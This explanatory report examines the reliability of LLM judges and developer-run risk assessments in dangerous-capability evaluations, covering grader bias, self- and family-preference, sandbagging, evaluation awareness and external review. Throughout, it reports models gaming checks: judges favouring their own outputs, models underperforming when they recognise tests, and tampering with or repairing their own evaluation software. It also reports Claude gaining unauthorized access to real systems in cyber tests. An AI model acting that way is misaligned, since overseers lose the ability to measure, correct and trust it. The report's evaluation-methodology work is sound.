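Graded scores, several graders and questions of uneven difficulty call for more than one formula. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that estimates how good the tested models are and how biased the judges are at the same time. In outline, it treats each score as a sum:

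score = average + grader + tested model + item + (grader with tested model) + (grader with item).

The grader term shows whether a judge is generally stricter or more lenient than people, and the item term shows which questions are hard. The interaction between grader and tested model would show self-preference, and the interaction between grader and item shows whether a judge misgrades particular questions. For a scale such as 1 to 10, the sum of these terms predicts a position on a hidden continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points convert that position into a mark. The gap between a 3 and a 4 therefore doesn't have to equal the gap between an 8 and a 9.

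The approach is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, with their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this for evaluations because evaluation data are often scarce or noisy. When there are many graders, the model can also include the assumption that graders of the same kind, human or LLM, are similar. The estimate for a grader that has given only a few scores then also uses data from the rest of its group.

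Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. In one example, people and judges mark answers to four questions, and a standard measure of agreement comes out below zero, which suggests that the graders have almost nothing in common. The fitted model shows that the judges are stricter than the people. Once the researchers remove each grader's average strictness, agreement rises substantially. An agreement figure alone could not have distinguished this case from one in which the judges marked at random. The distinction matters because an evaluator can correct for strictness but not for random marking.

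Evaluators can also use the fitted model to show that a judge is good enough. As with a claim that two models are equally capable, they set a margin beforehand and check that the whole plausible range of the difference between the judge's marks and human marks lies within it.

In the FUSE results, the judge's bias depends on severity, so a statistical model with a single grader term would capture the average bias but miss how it changes with severity. The evaluator would have to let the bias vary from item to item or with the experts' verdict, and each added term requires more expert marks. The statistical model also uses human scores as its reference, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share.

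### How many expert labels a judge can save

In the worked example, correcting the judge's 1,000 marks with 100 expert labels gave a margin of about 13 points. The margin would have been narrower, about nine points, if the evaluator had ignored the judge and the experts had instead marked 100 of the tested model's answers chosen at random.

Lee and colleagues found the same result when they compared human marking alone with corrected judge scores for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a test in which people choose the better of two answers. Human marking alone was more precise for every judge, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for its corrected scores to be more precise, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on an easier test.

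A better method, prediction-powered inference, combines the experts' marks with the judge's. It takes the judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the two sets of marks (expert minus judge) on a random sample. The sample must have the same mix of passing and failing answers as the full test. The evenly split sample in the example would give 35% instead of 29%. With a random sample the estimate is unbiased, and the evaluator can give the judge's marks less weight if they are uninformative. In the example, the best weighting reduces the margin to about seven points.

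Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better in this setting. However many answers the judge marks, it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model. The factor is then at most two. A judge can make 100 expert labels worth as much as 200, so it saves half of the labels at best.

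Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge marks about 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and experts still have to find out which. Here *ρ*² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels used with the judge are worth 180 without it. In the least favourable case, the judge passes every answer, which saves no expert labels even though it is still right 90% of the time.

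The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The judge and the experts both give yes-or-no marks.
- The experts mark a random sample of the answers.
- The method has to be unbiased, and it uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that the two accuracies are comparable.

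The limit can also apply to the many dangerous-capability tests on which models still fail most of the time, although the fourth assumption seems to exclude them, because the mathematics stays the same if passes and fails are swapped. The limit depends on whether the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the rarer outcome, so a judge that is right 90% of the time faces the same limit whether one answer in ten is usable or nine in ten are.

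A judge that relies on its own answers may not only save few labels but also rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right, while model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. Where the models are wrong, they give the same answer as the judge. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever all the tested models improve on the judge in this way. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the key for a general-knowledge test, the ranking of the ten best models changed a great deal.

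In the experiments, a judge could almost never halve the expert effort needed, and the possible saving was often much smaller, even when the judge was somewhat better than the tested model. The clear exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the leading models that judged it. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped a little. So a judge saves the least effort on new flagship models, whose risks are still unknown, and the most on old or small ones.

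Expert-written rubrics are one way around the limit because they can make judging much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum factor rises from two to four. That error rate is realistic when the rubric specifies what a good answer must identify, such as a contaminated growth medium, but much less realistic when the judge has to work out whether an unfamiliar protocol would succeed.

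## When the judge resembles the model it grades

If a judge gives extra points only to models like itself, it distorts the gaps between models, which would stay correct if every model got the same number of extra points. Evaluators find it hard to avoid using a judge that resembles some of the models it grades, because the few companies whose models can mark difficult answers also make many of the models under test.

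### Four possible causes

A judge may favour its own text or text from other models in its family, meaning a developer's line of related models, such as GPT or Claude. Models in the same family often share training data and writing style.

A judge can also share a mistake with the tested model. If both have learned the same wrong temperature for a procedure, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. It would do the same for any model that gave that answer, so this isn't favouritism.

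The way an evaluator presents the task can also make a judge lenient. This may happen when the evaluator places an answer in the conversation as the judge's own earlier reply, or states in the prompt that a low score will lead to another model being retrained or shut down.

The effect on a dangerous-capability score depends on what a high mark means:

| Cause | High marks for capable or harmful answers | High marks for safe answers |
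|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own text | Overstates the model's danger | Understates the model's danger |
| Preference for its family | Overstates the danger of every model in the family | Understates the danger of every model in the family |
| Shared mistakes | Overstates danger if the judge passes wrong answers, understates it if the judge rejects right ones | Understates danger if neither model recognises a hazard |
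| Leniency caused by the setting | Could go either way | Understates danger |

In a marginal comparison, overstating danger is the cautious mistake only when the inflated scores go to the model being evaluated. The judges in the Beam evaluation were also reference models, so if they favoured their own answers, Beam would seem to add less to the existing danger than it did.

### Separating family preference from strictness

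To test for family preference, an evaluator has several judges mark the same answers. Suppose that families P and Q each supply one judge and one tested model, and that 100 is the most dangerous score:

| | Model P's answers | Model Q's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 70 | 52 |
| Judge Q | 56 | 50 |

Judge P scores its own family's answers 18 points higher than model Q's, but they may really be more dangerous. It also scores them 14 points higher than judge Q does, but judge P may simply give higher marks to everyone. The evaluator can remove both effects by subtracting the gap between the judges on model Q's answers from their gap on model P's:

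(70 − 56) − (52 − 50) = 12.

These 12 points are judge P's preference for its own family plus judge Q's preference for its own. Two judges can't show how the total divides between them, but a third judge from an unrelated family can, provided it leans towards neither. Suppose judge R gives model P 54 and model Q 46, a gap of eight points. Judge P's gap was 18, so it added ten points to model P. Judge Q's gap was six, so it added two to model Q. With a danger threshold of 65, judge P's preference alone would be enough to put model P over it.

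*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models marking essays varied widely in strictness, and that the usual agreement statistics did not reveal this variation. Measuring it cost a few hundred dollars.

### Evidence of family preference

The most direct evidence for dangerous-capability tests comes from the harm scores in FUSE, the chemistry and biology study whose main judge was GPT-4o mini. Jin and colleagues compared its scores with the average from five judges of other families, none of them from the same family as a tested model. GPT-4o mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than that average, but scored answers from the other three tested families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. It therefore favored GPT answers by about five to seven points more than it favored the others.

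The judge's preference for GPT models made them look more dangerous, because higher scores mean more harm. The 12 models' average scores were so close that a six-point difference could change the ranking substantially. Subtracting six points from the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 would move them below every model from the other families. GPT-4o mini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.78 with the ranking by the other five judges.

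However, Jin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 7.9 points, and GPT-4o mini was the only judge with models from its own family in the test. It may have graded in an unusual way that happened to favor GPT answers. The study's experts marked too few answers to show whether GPT-4o mini or the other judges graded each family more accurately.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested family preference more systematically with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 general prompts. No judge saw its own answers, so any preference had to be for the family.

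Each comparison divided one point between two answers, so a judge could only score one answer higher by scoring the other lower. All four model families scored higher with their own judge than with the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7. By comparison, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, was about one point.

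Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen and Yi, as judges, each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. If the researchers had only compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen's preference would have appeared to be 16 points and Yi's zero. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so that comparison would have counted part of Qwen's quality as bias, while Yi's weak answers would have offset its bias.

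Awuni and colleagues also adjusted for human verdicts on 248 comparisons. This did not reduce the family effect, but the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they marked, so the adjustment could have missed small differences in quality. Adjusting for familiar wording reduced the effect by 61%. Judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Awuni and colleagues treat this as an association because they did not change the wording to see whether the preference disappeared.

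Newer models show a similar preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

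A sibling model would be little better as a judge than the model itself. Judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes models ranking their own answers, and Ansari and colleagues do not separate that preference from the preference for a sibling's answer. But if both averages give the answers equal weight, algebra implies a preference of about 1.4 places for a model's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

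GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra apparently graded strictly overall but less strictly on its own answers, so its raw scores alone would have been misleading.

### Two studies that found less

SecRespond, the test of how AI agents investigate computer intrusions, found that no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro to mark reports from 23 models, including several from the judges' own families. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of the checkpoints. They differed mainly in strictness, with GPT-5.4 Pro the strictest.

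Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the average of all three judges, including that judge, which would have made any preference for its own model family look smaller. If a judge scored its family six points above the other two judges, it would appear only four points above the average. The researchers also assessed the result from a chart and did not calculate the preference with a margin of error. Even so, a consistent gap of four points should have been visible.

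*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise early signs of risk to children. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and included them among the seven models it tested. Charts of the failure rates showed no strong family pattern, but a statistical analysis of 7,489 verdicts found that the odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower if the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. The analysis adjusted for each judge's strictness and each tested model's failure rate. An effect of that size would lower a 30% failure rate to about 23%.

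Here, the preference made models look safer. The *P* value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ probably exaggerates the certainty, because the analysis appears to treat verdicts on the same prompts as independent. The models' ranking stayed the same after Krishna-Kumar and colleagues adjusted for the preference, which is unsurprising given that failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%.

### What could explain the difference

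CAREBench's results fit the evidence for family preference better than its charts suggest. Its judges had about 1.4 times the odds of accepting an answer if it came from their own model family. The fully adjusted analysis by Awuni and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.35 for preferring an answer from the judge's own family. The two measures differ slightly, but the effects are similar in size.

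SecRespond is the real exception, probably because its judges could check reports against the known facts of staged intrusions, which left them less room to reward a familiar style. A security expert marked 600 of the same items, and the expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the judges'. The task also mattered in FUSE, where judges agreed much more on defence than on harm.

A rubric does not necessarily provide such facts. When Ansari and colleagues removed their rubric for 100 questions, the average preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. But their five criteria were broad, including clinical usefulness and completeness, so this does not show how a list of specific facts would have affected the preference. They also cite Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no criteria. Detailed rubrics may therefore reduce self-preference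 without removing it.

Ranking can also make a small preference look large. In the medical study, five of the eight models had similar average scores, and one place in the ranking among them corresponded to about one rubric point out of 25. By that rough conversion, 1.22 places is about 5% of the scale, not far from the FUSE result.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. When Claude Opus 5 compared its own answers with others, its own won 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. The cross-judge test accounts for differences in answer quality because every judge marks the same answers. But if only the related judge recognises that an unusual answer is correct, its accurate mark will look like bias. Ansari and colleagues' physician review was still incomplete, so their results show that the judges disagree in a consistent way but not which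 of them were right.

Rating the usefulness of an unfamiliar weapons protocol is more like the FUSE harm task than like grading against SecRespond's list of known facts, so evaluators should expect a model judge to show some preference for models from its own family.

### Mistakes that every judge shares

The cross-judge test cannot detect a mistake that all the judges make. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that passes every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones gives it 64. A judge that shares half of the model's misconceptions and passes 20 of the 40 wrong answers gives it 80. Other judges with the same misconceptions will also give it 80, and the test will show no family preference.

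Shared mistakes can also hide progress, because a new model that has learned the correct answer will lose marks if every judge still marks the old, wrong answer as correct.

Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found judges favoured models that functioned similarly to themselves. Model family is an imperfect guide to this similarity, so switching to another developer's model may not be enough to avoid the bias.

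An evaluator can check for this resemblance before choosing a judge by comparing the judge's wrong answers with the tested model's on multiple-choice questions. If two models each get 30% of four-option questions wrong, independently of each other and choosing among the wrong options at random, both will be wrong on 9% of the questions and will give the same wrong answer on 3%. Giving the same wrong answer on 12% would show that their mistakes are related. Some overlap is normal because difficult questions and tempting wrong options mislead many models, so comparing candidate judges is most useful. The best choice is an accurate judge with little overlap.

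### Judges that review their own work or know the stakes

A model may be more lenient when an action appears to be its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested this with ten frontier models on tasks that included reviewing code, using computers and leaking information. The models often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in the same reply as the rating or in one of their own earlier turns. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. Explicitly telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

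This bias is easy to miss in testing. A monitor may work well when a developer tests it on a fixed set of actions from other models, but be more lenient towards its own new actions. In Anthropic's self-assessment filter, Claude similarly assesses a conversation it has just taken part in. That filter mainly screens for harmful requests from users, so the bias may affect it less than it would affect a check on Claude's own behaviour.

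*Context Over Content* (2026) examined leniency towards another model by telling three judges that their scores would lead to the model's retraining, decommissioning or deployment. The judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, consequence and material. This combined figure doesn't show how often they became more lenient.

The paper predicted that judges would be stricter when their scores affected deployment, but they tended to be more lenient in that case too. This weakens the idea that the judges were protecting the other model from harm. They may instead avoid harsh verdicts when a prompt mentions serious consequences.

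The result does not show what would happen in a dangerous-capability test. A judge might overstate the model's capability by passing more wrong answers to avoid harsh verdicts, or understate it by failing correct answers to spare the model from restrictions.

### What each remedy leaves in place

A judge from another model family avoids the problem of a judge favoring text from itself or its family, or being lenient towards its own work. The judge must be unrelated to both the tested model and the reference model, and choosing one from a different developer does not guarantee this. For example, a tested model trained on the judge's answers may have picked up the judge's style. An unrelated judge can still make the same mistakes as the tested model or grade differently because of the stakes.

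Using judges from different model families reduces the effect of a judge's preference for its own family but doesn't remove it. If one of three equally weighted judges adds six points to the scores of models from its own family, their average score rises by two points. In CAREBench, Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight because that gave the best match with human verdicts, so the same preference would add 4.2 points. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore also calculated the results without Opus as a judge, and the Claude model being tested still had a relatively low failure rate.

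In a majority vote of three, the related judge affects the result only when the other two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the answers, and the related judge passes 70% of those when a fair judge would pass 50%. The model's overall pass rate then rises by four percentage points.

Panels do less about shared mistakes. If all the judges' errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *k* judges reduces the error as much as averaging

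*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth only 1.8. Adding more would never bring the figure to two. A panel also offers little protection against leniency caused by the stakes if every judge receives the same prompt.

Hiding the author's name has almost no effect on family preference, because judges react to the text. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. An evaluator could ask an unrelated model to rewrite every answer in the same style, but that model might correct or introduce technical mistakes. Grading each answer in a new conversation protects better against leniency towards the judge's own work. Leaving the consequences out of the prompt should reduce the influence of the stakes on the judge, although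 a capable judge may guess them from the questions.

Expert audits can reveal all four problems, but only if the experts mark enough answers from each model family. In FUSE, the judge's harm scores differed from the experts' with a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, experts would need to mark roughly 115 answers from the judge's family and 115 from other families to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point preference. Jin and colleagues' experts marked 50 harm answers in total.

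Experts can start with the answers on which the cross-judge test shows the related judge disagreeing with the others. They should also mark a random sample of answers that every judge passed, because these would include any mistakes the judges share. Experts can miss such a mistake too if they and the models learned it from the same literature. Only a test with a known outcome, such as a staged intrusion or a harmless laboratory experiment, would then reveal it.

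## When a developer's own model helps assess its risk

A biased judge distorts a test score, and experts can often find the error by marking some of the same answers. A release decision depends on much more than one score. In a risk report, a developer combines test results, monitoring records and arguments into an overall verdict, and its own models can help at every stage:

| Stage | Example | What could go wrong |
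|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing test software | Claude Opus 4.6 debugged the software for its own evaluations | One fault can change every score |
| Running experiments | A model picks the prompts and tools for the tested model, and decides when to stop | Too little effort looks like a lack of ability |
| Grading answers | OpenAI's models graded some of the biology tests for gpt-oss | The judge repeats the tested model's mistakes |
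| Reading transcripts | Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's tests and training | Nobody learns of an incident that the model misses |
| Drafting or reviewing the conclusion | Claude Mythos 5 reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report | The review covers only what the company already knew |

Readers of the finished report can question a weak argument, but they can't spot a mistake in the test software, because a wrong score looks like a correct one.

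### Opus 4.6 and its own test software

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. The company noted the risk that a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, could influence the software that measures its capabilities.

Anthropic thought the results were still valid because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. It promised to keep monitoring the practice.

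This reasoning is partly circular. A model able to tamper with a capability test might also be able to hide its goals in an alignment test, so finding no such goals is reassuring only if the alignment tests would have revealed them. Outside evaluators doubted that they would. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not reach a meaningful assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model showed so many signs of recognising that it was being tested. In March, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others.

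An ordinary bug is also more likely than sabotage. A model that is trying to get failing software to run can introduce one, and staff in a hurry may accept it. Anthropic's argument about the model's goals doesn't cover such bugs. One easy check is to mix in answers whose correct marks people already know, as Li did to detect a changed judge. If a bug changes 5% of marks at random, 40 such answers have an 87% chance of revealing it. If it changes only 1%, the chance is 33%. The check would miss a bug that affects only the tested model's answers, so someone still has to read the code changes.

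The software mattered less for one important verdict. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on their general impressions. A software bug could not have changed the survey results, but the respondents were all assessing their own employer's model.

### Claude as reviewer and investigator

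By August, keeping Claude away from Anthropic's test software would have been even harder. According to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's production systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The answer took 24 minutes. It began by disclosing that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also contained three criticisms:

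- One part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic published the report but called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

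The review was useful, since no outside reader could have found these weaknesses. But Mythos 5 was also one of the main models under assessment, and it only compared a draft with the company's records, which cannot reveal a risk that nobody recorded. Anthropic's February report, for example, did not cover the human-feedback platforms on which the biological-weapons filters had been off for months. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

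Searching transcripts has a similar weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

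Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But because there were only four known incidents to find, finding them all is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that catches only 47% of such incidents.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's verdicts

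In its March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR had read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and also drew on its own tests of the model. But it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

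The January incident weakens that last reason. It happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's observation was correct. But Anthropic did not discover it until August, which shows that a model can break into a real system without anyone noticing for months.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and did not think the report adequately supported it.

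The October review covered the misalignment section of the August report, in which Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as METR's best guess, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

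This review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

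METR has therefore tended to accept Anthropic's overall ratings while doubting the arguments for them. This matters because METR's agreement relies on the models' limited capabilities, which provide only temporary safety and are reassuring only if tests bring out everything the models can do. Anthropic's argument starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is wrong, METR's reason for agreeing is wrong too.

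### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes this might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Underperformance can corrupt a baseline as well as the tested model's score. In these invented cases, the danger threshold is 60:

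| Which model underperforms | Tested model, true and measured | Reference, true and measured | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model only | 65, 50 | 52, 52 | +13 | −2 |
| Reference only | 55, 55 | 65, 50 | −10 | +5 |
| Both | 65, 50 | 67, 52 | −2 | −2 |

If only the tested model scores below its true ability, a dangerous release appears to add nothing to the existing risk. If only the reference model scores too low, a harmless release looks like an advance, and the evaluator wrongly clears the reference. Other developers may then rely on that verdict. If both models underperform equally, the measured gap is correct, but the evaluator can't tell from the comparison that both are over the threshold. This is most plausible when the two models come from the same developer and have had similar training.

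A judge model's awareness of being tested can also undermine checks on its accuracy. If the judge recognises the expert-marked answers as a test, it may mark them more carefully than the rest. The evaluator would then correct the judge's other scores using error rates that are too low. Mixing the expert-marked answers in with the others, in the same format, makes them harder to recognise.

Evaluators look for underperformance partly by using AI models to review the written reasoning of the model being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence in the results.

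A model's reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to write what a grader will reward. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi lists the exposure of Claude's reasoning to grading pressure among the problems in the August report.

### Does every judge need another judge?

If an evaluator uses a second model to check a judge, the second model also needs checking, as does any third model used to check it. This regress seems to leave every automated result without a foundation. The usual reply is that the regress ends at any check that does not depend on a model. How much such a check helps depends on what it is and on how far the tested model's abilities exceed those of human experts.

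Expert labels work as long as experts can recognise a good answer, even one they could not have produced. A virologist who would not have thought of a remedy may still see that it makes sense. But when models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, more opinions from similar experts could not fully settle which was right. If experts need an AI model to explain an answer before they can mark it, the check again depends on a model.

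A laboratory experiment can settle a dispute between experts and models by showing whether the culture grows or dies. But such experiments are slow. Active Site's trial took eight weeks and still could not rule out a large benefit from the models. Someone must also judge what success with a harmless virus implies about a dangerous one.

Evaluations can go furthest beyond human ability on tasks where success can be checked by running the model's solution. Evaluators can see that a cyberattack opened a locked system without understanding how it worked. However, someone has to write the program that checks for success, and if the tested model repairs that program, as Opus 4.6 did, the evaluation again relies on the model it is testing. A model can also pass by cheating.

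All of these checks are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A single working attack proves an ability, while a failure may be due to inability, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. Most safety claims are claims that a model cannot do something. Evaluators can make these claims more credible by trying hard to disprove them, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous, but a failed task still can't provide as much certainty as a successful one.

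Some risks can't be measured by running a single task. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall. In such cases people have to make the final judgement, so it matters who they are and what evidence they can see.

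### Outside evaluators with inside access

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls into them.

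Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including in how evaluations can go wrong, and must be independent, which rules out holding Anthropic shares.

Greater access does not always give the public more evidence. In the assessment of research acceleration, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted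 information was important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders need the evidence to evaluate the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether it had investigated well, and companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

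In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR.

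Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it cannot stop a release. The evidence on its independence is mixed. METR published harsh criticism in October while Anthropic still held a veto, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings, and readers who cannot see the evidence behind them cannot tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed too.

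Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators need methods that others can repeat, which may require access to a model's weights. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### A checklist for reviewers

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. If details would be hazardous to publish, it recommends that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

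Suppose a developer claims that its new model, Kestrel 4, needs no biological safeguards. The model scored 44% on 200 written questions about failed cell cultures, below the danger threshold of 50% and below the 47% of its predecessor, Kestrel 3. The checklist combines points from the standard with questions about the developer's own models and outside access:

| Question | What the reviewer finds |
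|---|---|
| What danger does the test concern, and which result would rule it out? | Help for novices in the laboratory. The developer set the 50% threshold in advance |
| Which version did the developer test, and with what safeguards? | The release version, which refused 16 questions. The developer counted them as wrong |
| How uncertain is the score? | The developer gives no margin |
| Why is the reference model suitable? | The developer had cleared Kestrel 3 itself, using an older test |
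| Which models helped with the evaluation? | Kestrel 3 graded the answers, and Kestrel 4 repaired the test software |
| Do experts agree with the judge? | On 90% of answers, but all of them came from Kestrel 3 |
| What evidence is there against underperformance? | None |
| Did anyone dispute the result, and how long did they have? | One employee did. The developer released the model four days later |
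| What could outsiders see, and what could the developer remove? | One evaluator read the report but not the model's answers |

With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the range of 37% to 51% already includes the threshold. Counting the refusals as correct would raise the score to 52%.

The reviewer then asks experts to mark a random sample of 60 of Kestrel 4's answers. The experts find that the judge rejected six good answers and passed one bad one, a net error of five in 60. Correcting for this adds about eight points to the score, raising it to 52%, give or take about ten points, even with refusals counted as wrong. Counting refusals as right would raise it to about 60%.

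The comparison with Kestrel 3 isn't enough to support the claim, because the judge may have made similar mistakes on that model's answers, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that Kestrel 3 is safe. Before relying on the test, the developer should have someone check the repaired software and then test a helpful-only version of Kestrel 4. Until then, it can claim only that the model scored close to the threshold and may be above it.
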